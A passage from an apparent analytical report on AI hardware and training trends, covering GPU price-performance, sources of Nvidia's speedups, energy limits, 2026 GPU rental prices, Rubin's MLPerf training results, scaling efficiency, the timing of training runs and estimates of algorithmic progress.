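The per-dollar rates are closer than they first seem, ranging from 33% to 49% a year. All of them use peak speeds from specification sheets. The sales-weighted figure also depends partly on 4-bit arithmetic, even after the adjustment for bits. The B300, which is the GB300's processor sold without an Nvidia CPU, reaches 14,000 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits but only 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying by the number of bits gives scores of 56,000 and 36,000, or about 165 and 106 times the P100's. Epoch AI's "roughly 200 times" is closer to the 4-bit ratio, so a lab that trains in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic has gained less than the series suggests.

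Pricing also affects the series. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch AI counts only what Google pays to have the chip made, while Nvidia's prices include its profit margin.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia often presents a much steeper trend. In 2023, Dally showed a chart in which the speed of a single chip running a trained model rose 1,000-fold in ten years, or doubled every year, from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Dally also split the gain into its sources, which matters more for forecasting than the total because some of the sources are nearly used up.

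Dally extended the chart to the Blackwell generation in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a talk at the National University of Singapore. The chart now shows a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years.

| Source | Gain, 2012 to H100 | Gain, 2012 to Blackwell | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | A few more times at most |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | About 13× (implied by the total) | Hardly |
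| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× | Yes, but slowly |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | 2× | Perhaps |
| Two dies in one package | none | 2× | Yes, at the cost of more silicon |
| Total | 1,000× | About 5,000× | |

Number formats contributed most to the speedup. The K20X used FP32, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and the Blackwell figure is for 4-bit numbers. Two tricks make 4-bit numbers accurate enough to use. Most values in a network lie close to zero, so the chip can cut off the few very large ones and use its 16 available values for the range where most values lie. Dally says this makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. The chip also stores a separate scale for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit per number. Dally expects formats with fewer than 4 bits, but thinks they will be harder than the move from FP32 to FP16, and the number of bits can be halved only twice more before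 it reaches 1.

Complex instructions reduced overhead, the energy a chip uses to organise its work. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding one instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. On older GPUs, each instruction did one multiplication and one addition, which took 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy went on overhead. Since 2017, one instruction has been able to multiply two small matrices, which is 128 operations at once. On the chips Nvidia now sells, overhead is about 11% of the energy used for arithmetic. Removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the total, so this source of improvement is close to exhausted.

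Sparsity speeds up a GPU when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, because the chip skips the zeros and finishes in half the time. Developers meet this requirement by setting a trained network's smallest weights to zero and then training it a little more, so an ordinary training run gains little from sparsity. Requiring more zeros could give a further speedup if networks stayed accurate.

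Better manufacturing made GPUs only 3× faster in 12 years, or about 10% a year. The spacing of the wires on the chip shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the "28 nanometre" and "4 nanometre" processes, although the numbers in those names differ by a factor of seven. Dally expects future gains to come less from manufacturing and more from chip design.

The last doubling came from putting two dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, into one package and calling it one GPU. Dally admitted that this was cheating a little. It makes each GPU faster, but it uses twice the silicon and doesn't by itself improve speed per dollar.

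Without sparsity, the H100 does about 250 times as many FP16 operations per second as the K20X did in FP32, so training in 16-bit arithmetic did not get a 1,000-fold gain. A 250-fold gain over ten years is about 74% a year, close to the 69% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's fastest chip in each year.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used an even steeper version, known as Huang's law. It compares the P100's FP16 speed in 2016 with the Blackwell B200's 4-bit sparse speed in 2024. That is also a 1,000-fold gain, but in only eight years, or 138% a year, the top of the published range. At 16 bits without sparsity, the B200 is about 130 times as fast as the P100, or 84% a year, and part of that gain comes from the B200's second die.

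The step from the H100 to Blackwell is the best guide to how much each source of speedup still contributes. Dally's chart shows a fivefold speedup between them. The move to 4 bits doubled the speed, the second die doubled it again, and manufacturing added about 20%. The specifications are consistent with this breakdown. At 8 bits, the Blackwell B300 is 2.25 times as fast as the H100, so after three years each of its two dies is only about 12% faster than the H100's single die.

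Speed per dollar still rose a good deal over the same period, partly because of how Nvidia set its prices. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 cost about 1.4 times as much as an H100 but had twice the silicon. A company that faces more competition, or wants to sell more chips, can improve price-performance this way only until its profit margin runs out.

### How close the limits are

The best-known forecast of when GPUs will stop improving is Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress in FP32 speed. Both features have limits. They assumed that a transistor cannot shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that a core needs a minimum number of transistors, which they estimated from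 past chips.

In the median of 1,000 simulated futures, transistors stop shrinking in 2030, and in 2033 designers run out of ways to fit in more cores. Simulated speeds level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32.

If speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, the matrix cores in Nvidia's B300, one of its newest chips, reach about 1.1×10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which is above that range. But Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left matrix cores out. The H100's 16,896 ordinary cores, doing two operations per cycle at just under 2 GHz, reach about 6.7×10¹³ FLOP/s, which is still below the range.

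The forecast has therefore not failed, but it describes a part of the chip that now does little of the arithmetic in training. Nearly all of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so designers have used their transistors for matrix cores instead. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also left out chips with several stacked layers of circuits, which could raise the limit further.

Their date for the end of miniaturisation may also be too early, because their model uses process names as a measure of transistor size. Dally's figures show that the sizes in those names have shrunk faster than the wires. But manufacturing matters more now than it did when they wrote. A slowdown in manufacturing was easy to miss while number formats and complex instructions were providing gains of 10× or more. Those sources are running out, so a slowdown would soon show up in the speed of new chips.

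Energy sets a limit regardless of core design. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated the minimum energy an ordinary silicon chip could use per operation. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for sending signals along the wires between them, using a range of plausible values for the size and number of each.

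Energy efficiency can still improve by an estimated 50 to 1,000 times. For FP16 arithmetic, there is an estimated 50% chance that progress will stop before efficiency reaches about 200 times the H100's 1.4×10¹² FLOP per joule.

At the historical rate of 55% a year, a 200-fold gain in operations per joule would take about 12 years from the H100's release in 2022, or until the mid-2030s. A 50-fold gain would take until roughly 2031, and a 1,000-fold gain until roughly 2038. But recent progress has been far slower. At 8 bits, the B300 does about 1.4 times as many operations per joule as the H100, which is a gain of 13% a year, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take more than 40 years. The physical limit is thus a long way off, and engineers may find further gains too hard or too expensive before they reach it.

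None of this directly limits price-performance. Ho and colleagues note that energy is only a small part of the cost of computation. If chips stopped getting faster, manufacturers could still make the same designs more cheaply for years, and more competition could cut Nvidia's margin. Price-performance would then probably improve more slowly than the trends in the table, because better chips would no longer contribute.

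### Better chips and more chips

The total computing power that companies can buy grows much faster than the computing power of a single chip. The computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is down from about 6× in 2023, when demand surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and a lull between chip generations would look the same.

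A forecaster needs to know how much of this comes from better hardware, and can work this out from the quarterly figures behind Epoch AI's price-performance series by comparing each year's fourth quarter with the previous year's.

| Period | Computing power sold | Performance per dollar | Dollars spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to late 2024 | 3.6× | 1.4× | 2.5× |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.6× |

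In the first year, most of the growth came from higher spending. In the second, more than half came from better value for money, because buyers were switching to Blackwell chips. Once that switch is complete, the total can keep growing at 2.5× a year only if spending speeds up again or the next generation of chips brings a similar gain.

Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. Computing power per watt therefore grew by about a third a year, and the rest of the growth came from building more capacity. Shipments of Google's TPUs also grew through both more and faster chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% and their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so each chip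 was about a fifth faster on average.

Peak speed also understates what newer chips can do when they run AI agents, because that work depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. By an Epoch AI index that counts both, capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×.

The supply of computation for training can grow faster than chips improve for a long time. By Dally's count, the computation needed to train a leading model rose 10-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. Faster chips accounted for a factor of 5,000, and the remaining factor of 2,000 had to come from using many chips at once.

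### What a dollar bought in 2026

Price-performance falls when chips get more expensive, even if the chips themselves keep improving. That happened to companies that rented GPUs in 2026.

In October the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published GPU rental prices collected by Ornn Data, which tracks the market. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the price of renting an H200 had risen 160% since January, a B200 120% and an H100 35%. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives rises of 143%, 111% and 54%. The two outlets probably drew on different charts, because iXBT's figures run from 9% to 143%, the same range that Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents stood above a normal six-year depreciation schedule. By either set of figures, rents for the H200 and B200 roughly doubled or more.

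At the 49% yearly improvement in Epoch AI's series, a 120% rise in price cancels about two years of progress. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. At Ornn's late-2026 H200 price of $6.53 an hour, the training run of 35 million chip-hours described earlier would cost about $230 million, more than twice the top of the earlier estimate.

The cause seems to be demand rather than a problem with the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported earlier in the year that H100 rents had risen 40%, which it attributed to soaring use of Anthropic's models, the growing popularity of open models, and AI companies spending newly raised money. iXBT cautions that the Ornn data cannot separate these causes from limits on the supply of chips, data centres or electricity.

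Advertised GPU rental prices rose less for older chips than for the newest ones. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks listings from 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips, but only from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023. Some of the increase for the newest chips reflects a change in the models on offer, because a B300 costs more than the models that made up the group two years earlier.

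Evidence on purchase prices is much thinner. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out GPUs, found H100s offered for $25,000 to $35,000 in July. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for one in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Spheron's figures are asking prices, but they suggest that a four-year-old design had hardly lost value. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series stops at the end of 2025, so nobody has yet measured how much computing power the average dollar spent on chips bought in 2026.

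GPU rents may already have peaked. In late November SpaceX, which rents out AI data centres, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and offered H200s for early 2027 at around $5, well below Ornn's price. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic had decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. One supplier with empty capacity is weak evidence about the whole market, but it fits the usual pattern in which new supply ends a shortage.

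Rents and purchase prices measure different costs. A lab that owns its chips, or signed a long contract before rents rose, pays the old price and still benefits from better hardware. A lab that has to rent more capacity now pays extra because of the shortage. This difference mostly disappears over ten years, but over one or two it can exceed the entire improvement in the chips.

### What would settle the future rate

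Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is the first real test of how much speed design improvements can still add. It has started to ship, but Nvidia had recorded no sales of it by July 2026. Its manufacturing process fits about 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area as Blackwell's. If a Rubin die is about 1.4 times as fast as a Blackwell die at 16 bits, design improvements have added little beyond the extra transistors. A gain of 2× or more would mean designers still have room to improve speed without lower precision or more silicon.

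Once Epoch AI's sales-weighted series includes 2026 and 2027, it will show whether price-performance is still improving at the recent rate. At 49% a year, the average dollar spent in late 2027 should buy about 2.2 times as much performance as in late 2025. At the older rate of 33%, it should buy about 1.8 times as much. A result well below 1.8 times would suggest that the Blackwell gain was a one-off.

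Much also depends on whether labs can train their largest models at 4 bits without losing quality. So far, the fastest 4-bit speeds have mainly helped companies that run trained models. If a large training run using mostly 4-bit arithmetic matched the quality of a 16-bit run, labs would get several years of advertised speedups in training at once. It would also use up most of the gains still available from lower precision, which has been the biggest source of past speedups.

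## How much of a chip's speedup reaches a training run

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which began shipping in 2026, does 8-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast at peak as its predecessor, the GB300. In a November 2026 benchmark, it trained a large language model 1.94 times as fast. Unlike the peak figure, the benchmark result also reflects the other things chips do during training, such as loading data, exchanging results and waiting for each other.

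### What happens besides arithmetic

In every training step, the chips lose time in several places.

One limit is memory bandwidth. A GB300 has to do about 625 operations on each byte it loads to reach its peak 8-bit speed. Rubin has to do about 910, because Nvidia raised arithmetic speed 3.5-fold but memory bandwidth only 2.4-fold. The small steps between matrix multiplications do far fewer operations per byte, so they speed up only 2.4-fold.

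Communication between chips takes more time. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which fill 671 GB at 8 bits each, while a Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory. Labs therefore split the model's layers and matrices across many chips, which have to pass partial results to each other several times in every layer. Chips that work on different parts of a batch must also combine their results before updating the weights.

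DeepSeek-V3 adds to this traffic because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Only 37 billion parameters process any one token, which saves a lot of arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips. In a reference version that MLCommons (2026) published for benchmarking, the experts of a single layer are spread across 64 GPUs in eight servers, and each token can travel to as many as four of those servers.

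Finally, all the chips have to finish a step before the next one begins, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the run and a broken one can stop it. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. Meta still trained productively more than 90% of the time because its software saved progress often and restarted automatically. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster ten times as large would stop about every 18 minutes. Faster chips help because a lab needs fewer of them for the same run.

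### Why a threefold gain becomes a twofold one

Suppose a step takes one second, of which arithmetic takes 0.8 seconds and everything else 0.2. A new chip triples the speed of arithmetic and changes nothing else. The arithmetic now takes 0.27 seconds and the step 0.47, so training runs about 2.1 times as fast. In general,

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

where f is the share of time spent on arithmetic and k is how many times faster the arithmetic gets. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

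The share of the speedup that is lost grows with each generation. Arithmetic now takes only 57% of the step, so another threefold gain in its speed would make training just 1.6 times as fast. Faster arithmetic alone could never make the original step more than five times as fast. With the first threefold gain, peak performance tripled while utilisation fell by almost 30%, for example from 40% to 29%.

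Real systems depart from the formula because memory and networks also improve, though more slowly than compute. If everything else in the example had become 1.5 times as fast, the step would take 0.4 seconds and the overall gain would be 2.5×.

Chips also communicate while they compute, and Nvidia describes tuning its networks so that this traffic "stays hidden behind compute". If a step has 0.8 seconds of arithmetic and 0.5 seconds of communication running at the same time, the communication adds no time. If a faster chip cuts the arithmetic to 0.27 seconds, the step still takes 0.5 seconds, so a threefold speedup in arithmetic makes the step only 1.6 times as fast. A network that was fast enough for one generation of chips can therefore limit the speedup from the next.

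### Rubin against its predecessors

The best public evidence comes from MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. It measures how long a system takes to train a set model to a set quality, so arithmetic that does not help the model learn does not improve the result. Rubin first appeared in version 6.1, published on 16 November 2026. According to Nvidia (2026), with 1,024 GPUs, Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the GB300.

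The table compares this with the chips' specifications. It divides Nvidia's figures for 72-GPU racks of Rubin, GB300 and GB200 (an earlier Blackwell chip) by 72. Some Blackwell figures assume sparsity (skipping zeros), so the table uses the lower speeds that Verda, a GPU rental company, lists for the GB300, and halves the GB200's speeds in the same way.

| Per GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin vs GB300 | Rubin vs GB200 |
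|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit peak (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 10 | 15 | 35 | 2.3× | 3.5× |
| 8-bit peak | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| 16-bit peak | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4× | 2.4× |
| Links to GPUs in the same rack (TB/s) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| Measured on DeepSeek-V3 | | | | 1.94× | 2.7× |

The share of the peak gain that reached the training run depends on the number format. CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran its own GB300 tests in June 2026 in 8-bit arithmetic. Rubin's 1.94× speedup was 55% of the possible 3.5× if both chips used 8 bits in November, or 83% of the possible 2.3× if both used 4 bits. A training run also keeps some of the calculations most sensitive to rounding at 16 bits, where Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast. Rubin's extra transistors could account for most of that gain, so design improvements seem to have added little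 at 16 bits.

DeepSeek-V3 was also Rubin's best result. In Nvidia's comparison across seven tests, the gain per GPU was 1.4× for a recommendation system and for a reinforcement-learning test, 1.5× for an image generator and for fine-tuning Llama 2, 1.6× for two smaller language models and 2× for DeepSeek-V3. Four of the seven gains are smaller than any ratio in the table, so something not listed on a specification sheet must have limited them. Likely causes are fixed delays, data preparation and software not yet tuned for the new chip. Nvidia reports that reruns with newer software have cut Rubin's times on three of the tests, though MLCommons has not verified those results.

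CoreWeave compared Rubin with the older GB200. On 256 GPUs, Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 in 17.65 minutes, 2.7 times as fast as CoreWeave's own GB200 run. On a single rack of 72 GPUs, it trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 7.16 minutes instead of 13.70, only 1.9 times as fast. Rubin's peak speed is 3.5 times the GB200's at both 4-bit and 8-bit precision. Links between racks cannot explain the smaller gain on Llama, because that test used only one rack. A more likely reason is that each GPU has little work per step when a small model is spread over 72 of them, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

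The speedup also depends on the baseline. CoreWeave's figures imply that its GB200 run took about 48 minutes, while Google trained the same model on 256 GB300s in 31.96 minutes. The GB300 was about 1.5 times as fast, although the two chips have the same 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth. The GB300 has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, and the companies tuned their systems differently. Nvidia projects a fourfold gain for Rubin over the GB200, more than either measurement. It expects Rubin to train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs. At CoreWeave's 2.7×, Rubin would need 37% as many.

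### Faster training on the same chips

Software improvements complicate these comparisons because they keep making the older chip faster. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German trade-press review of the results, reports that software tuning alone raised performance on unchanged Nvidia hardware by 20% to 85%, depending on the model, and on unchanged AMD hardware by about 20%. It also reports that coding agents now help monitor training and adjust the low-level programs that run on the chip.

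The DeepSeek-V3 results are consistent with this. The best time on 8,192 GB300s fell from 2.02 minutes in June to 1.53 in November, a speedup of about 32%. Anyone who compared Rubin's November time with the GB300's June time would have credited Rubin with part of that gain.

Software improvements can bring larger gains when the software starts out using little of a chip's capacity. Nvidia reports that six months of improvements to JAX, a programming framework developed at Google, made DeepSeek-V3 training nearly ten times as fast on 256 GPUs. Each GPU now delivers 1,025 trillion FLOP/s. If the GPUs were GB300s, as in Nvidia's neighbouring example, that is about 20% of their 8-bit peak, so JAX was using about 2% six months earlier.

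A full training run is a useful check on whether utilisation is falling. DeepSeek's pre-training run, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours, according to *Primers • DeepSeek V3*. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the run needed about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, an average of 343 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. DeepSeek used the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which has slower links. The H800's 8-bit peak is about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so utilisation was about 17%.

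| | H800, full run in 2024 | GB300, Nvidia's tuned software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak | 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.5× |
| Delivered | 0.34×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.03×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 3× |
| Utilisation | 17% | 20% | |

These percentages look low beside Epoch AI's usual 30–50%, mostly because they are fractions of the 8-bit peak. As fractions of the 16-bit peak, they are 35% and 41%. On either measure, the full gain from the H800 to the GB300 reached training. But the comparison favours the newer chip, because DeepSeek's figure comes from a run of several weeks on slower links, while Nvidia's comes from a test its engineers had spent months optimising. New chips usually seem to deliver well below their peak gain at launch and recover much of the difference over the next year or two. This delay matters a good deal to a two-year forecast but little to a ten-year one.

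### A few minutes is not a training run

The DeepSeek-V3 test on 1,024 GB300s used about 137 GPU-hours. Pre-training the model took DeepSeek roughly 19,000 times as many, on slower chips. MLCommons keeps the test affordable by starting from an already trained model.

A finished model has little left to learn from the test's text. MLCommons solved this problem for an earlier test, based on Llama 3.1 405B, by replacing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The model then has to adapt to a new vocabulary, and its error falls predictably. The DeepSeek-V3 test also uses a different tokenizer. At first, the change sent too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, which would have distorted about half of the benchmark's running time. MLCommons therefore trained the model for another 50 steps before saving the starting point. Timing stops when the loss reaches 3.6.

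The part of training that MLPerf times resembles the steady middle of a real run, and the benchmark tests that part well. MLCommons (2026) describes another of its benchmarks, for a model with 21 billion parameters, as "a representative sliver of end-to-end training". But in the four-minute MLPerf run, very few chips fail, nobody pauses to investigate a strange result, and engineers have tuned every setting in advance. MLPerf therefore captures the losses from memory and communication but leaves out most of those from faults and interruptions. No lab has yet published the utilisation of a Rubin run lasting several weeks, which would include those losses.

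In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. One set of chips generates the attempts while another trains on them, and some of a chip's speedup can be lost when the training chips sit idle waiting for attempts. In a new MLPerf test of this kind, Google ran both jobs at once on 640 of its Ironwood TPUs, and the training chips waited less than 3% of the time. But Hardwareluxx found that, for both Rubin and the GB300, adding chips helped much less in this test than in ordinary pre-training. As labs use more compute for reinforcement learning, pre-training results will become a less reliable guide to how long a whole run takes.

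### How many chips can share a run

Adding chips is the other way to speed up a run, but part of the gain is lost here too. Scaling efficiency is the share of the ideal speedup that a run achieves. If four times as many chips finish 3.9 times as fast, efficiency is 97%. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports 97% for Rubin between 256 and 1,024 GPUs. The other rows below are based on times for the same test from Hardwareluxx, CoreWeave and IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*.

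| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Speedup | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 256 → 1,024 | 16.12 → 4.14 | 3.9× from 4× the chips | 97% |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 → 4,096 | 5.03 → 2.62 | 1.9× from 2× | 96% |
| Google Ironwood | 4,096 → 8,192 | 2.62 → 1.70 | 1.5× from 2× | 77% |
| GB300 (June) | 2,048 → 8,192 | 5.54 → 2.02 | 2.7× from 4× | 69% |
| GB300 (November) | 1,024 → 10,240 | 8.03 → 1.38 | 5.8× from 10× | 58% |

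Efficiency holds up to a few thousand chips and then drops. The test requires a batch of at least 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens. That is 15 sequences per chip on 1,024 chips but only 1.5 on 10,240, so each chip does little arithmetic between exchanges with the others.

A lab can restore the balance with a larger batch, but only up to a point. The batch is the sample of text the chips use at each step to estimate how to change the weights. Each step needs the weights from the step before, so the steps have to run in order, and a larger batch helps only if the run then needs fewer steps. As with an opinion poll, a larger sample gives a better estimate, but beyond a certain size the extra text adds almost nothing.

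McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps. With a batch four times as large, it needs 1.25 times the minimum, so it finishes in 62.5% of the time on four times as many chips and uses 2.5 times the compute. The critical size varied by task, from thousands of photographs in image recognition to millions of game situations for a program that played the video game Dota 2. It also grew during training as the model's error fell, since a better model has subtler things left to learn and needs more text to detect them. Larger batches are therefore useful for harder problems and better models, which is partly why the limit has not stopped anyone so far.

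The limit may return for much larger runs. DeepSeek's pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 H800s. At its largest batch size, 63 million tokens, that is about 235,000 steps, or one every 20 seconds. A run with ten times the text and the same batch size would need 2.35 million steps. To finish in three months, it would have to complete a step every 3.3 seconds, probably on a larger model.

A training step has a minimum duration because the computation must pass through the layers in order, forward and then backward, and chips must exchange results at each layer. Each exchange takes some minimum time, however little data it carries, and faster arithmetic doesn't reduce that minimum.

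*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, Epoch AI, 2024) finds that, for a three-month run, moving data significantly lowers utilisation above about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time. Such a run would be infeasible above about 10³¹ FLOP, even at low utilisation. At 2024 growth rates, the largest runs would reach the first threshold around 2027.

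Both thresholds assume that batches grow no faster than past experience suggests. Larger batches, or networks with fewer, wider layers, would allow much larger runs. Rubin's jump in memory bandwidth, well above the long-term trend, should also raise the first threshold. It does little for the second, which depends on delays that extra bandwidth does not remove.

### Why runs have not become shorter

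DeepSeek could repeat its 2024 run in under four days on 10,240 current GB300s if each delivered the 1,025 trillion FLOP/s that Nvidia reports, or in about six days at the efficiency in the last row of the table. Yet the length of the largest runs has grown 1.4× a year, according to Epoch AI. That trend reaches nine months around 2027, which implies that the longest runs of 2026 last about six months.

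Part of the reason is the scaling efficiency just described. When a fixed job runs on more chips, each chip has less work to do between data exchanges, while a larger model gives each chip more. John Gustafson made this point about scientific computing in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). In practice, people with a bigger machine choose a bigger problem that takes about as long as the old one, whereas Amdahl's formula assumes they run the same problem. On a machine with 1,024 processors, Gustafson's team achieved speedups above 1,000 by letting the problem grow. Training runs behave the same way, so extra hardware is more useful for training a larger model than for repeating an old run faster.

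Customers choose between models largely on ability, so developers usually gain more from using faster chips to train a better model by the original date than from releasing the same model a few weeks earlier. The final training run is also a small part of development. Months of experiments come before it, and further training and safety tests come after, so halving its length shortens the whole development cycle by much less than half.

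Long training runs tie up chips and delay the discovery of mistakes, and their methods become outdated. The best length for a run therefore depends on how fast chips and methods improve while it is under way.

### When to wait for better chips

In a partly humorous 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona showed that a long enough calculation will finish sooner if the researchers wait and then buy a better machine, provided computers keep improving.

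Suppose a run would take T years on the chips a fixed budget buys today, and that price-performance doubles every D years. If the lab waits w years before buying its chips, the run takes T × 2^(−w/D), so it finishes after

w + T × 2^(−w/D) years.

A short delay moves the start back by the length of the delay. It also shortens the run, by T × ln 2 / D times the delay, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Waiting pays only if the second effect is larger, which means T × ln 2 / D must exceed 1. So the lab should wait only if

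T > D / ln 2.

Waiting for faster computers gets a computation done sooner only if it would take longer than a certain threshold on today's computers. Astronomers put that threshold at 26 months when computers doubled in speed every 18 months. GPU price-performance has recently doubled every 1.7 years, which raises the threshold to about 2.5 years. No lab trains one model for that long, so better chips alone are not a reason to delay a training run.

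Algorithmic progress lowers the threshold, because a lab that starts now also commits itself to today's methods. If that progress cuts the compute needed by about 3× a year, the combined gain is 1.49 × 3, or about 4.5× a year. The threshold is then one year divided by the natural logarithm of that gain, or eight months.

| What improves each year | Combined gain | Wait only if the run would take longer than |
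|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.49× | 1.5× | 2.5 years |
| Chips 1.49×, algorithms 2× | 3× | 11 months |
| Chips 1.49×, algorithms 3× | 4.5× | 8 months |
| Chips 1.49×, algorithms 10× | 15× | 4.4 months |

Epoch AI's nine-month ceiling corresponds to a combined gain of about 3.8× a year. The last row matters more because its 10× gain is within the plausible range for algorithms. If that figure is right, a six-month run is already too long, and labs would do better to spend some of that time on experiments first.

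Near the threshold, waiting makes little difference to the finishing date. At a speedup of 4.5× a year, the best wait for a 12-month run is about three months. The run then takes eight months and finishes about three weeks earlier than if it had started immediately. The saving in money is larger, because the run uses a third less computing time. For a two-year run, the best wait is almost nine months, and training finishes seven months sooner.

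The formula leaves out several things that favour starting early. A lab can save a half-trained model and continue on newer chips, which captures much of the hardware gain without delaying the start, although changing the network's design partway through is harder. A lab that starts early also learns from the run and can earn money from the model sooner. Price-performance can also worsen for a while, as it did for companies that rented GPUs in 2026.

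A lab that delays its largest run can use its chips for experiments in the meantime. Labs do something close to this when they test ideas at small scale for months and commit to one large run once the methods look good enough.

The threshold limits growth from longer training runs, which have multiplied training compute by about 1.53 a year. If the largest runs already last close to six months, run length can keep growing at that rate for perhaps one more year. Once runs stop getting longer, raw training compute would grow at about 2.7× a year instead of 4.2×, even if chips and budgets kept improving as before.

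## How much progress comes from algorithms, and whether it needs more compute

If the largest training runs stop getting longer around 2027, effective compute will depend more on algorithmic progress, the least certain of the four sources of growth. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.35× to 60× a year. Over five years, the lowest rate would multiply effective compute by about 4.5 and the highest by almost 800 million.

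Researchers also disagree about whether better algorithms would help without larger training runs. If the gains depend on scale, slower improvement in chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

### Two ways to measure it

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a score on some test, find the model that reached it with the least training compute as of each date, and fit a trend line through those models. If the first model to reach the score used 10²⁵ FLOP and another reached it 18 months later with 10²⁴, the compute required fell tenfold, or about 4.6× a year.

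Few models have both a comparable score and a reliable compute figure, so each line is based on only a few points, and one odd pair can ruin it. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about equally well with about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month for a year, it would total 5¹², or 244 million×, as Epoch AI points out. More likely, xAI used more compute than the result required. Errors in compute estimates also distort the line, because the method looks for the model that used the least compute at each level, and that will often be one whose compute was underestimated.

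The other method fits a formula to many models at once. A simple version is

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the ability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Researchers can estimate k from a family of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes. They then measure how fast b rises over time. The compute needed for a fixed ability falls each year by a factor of e^(yearly rise in b / k).

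*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 179 models after putting their scores on 38 tests onto a single scale. It found a k of 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, which gives e^1.77, or about 6× a year. But k came from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the result depends on which family is used. It is 4× a year with k from Llama 2 and 20× with k from Llama 3.1. With a smaller k, the formula attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to algorithms.

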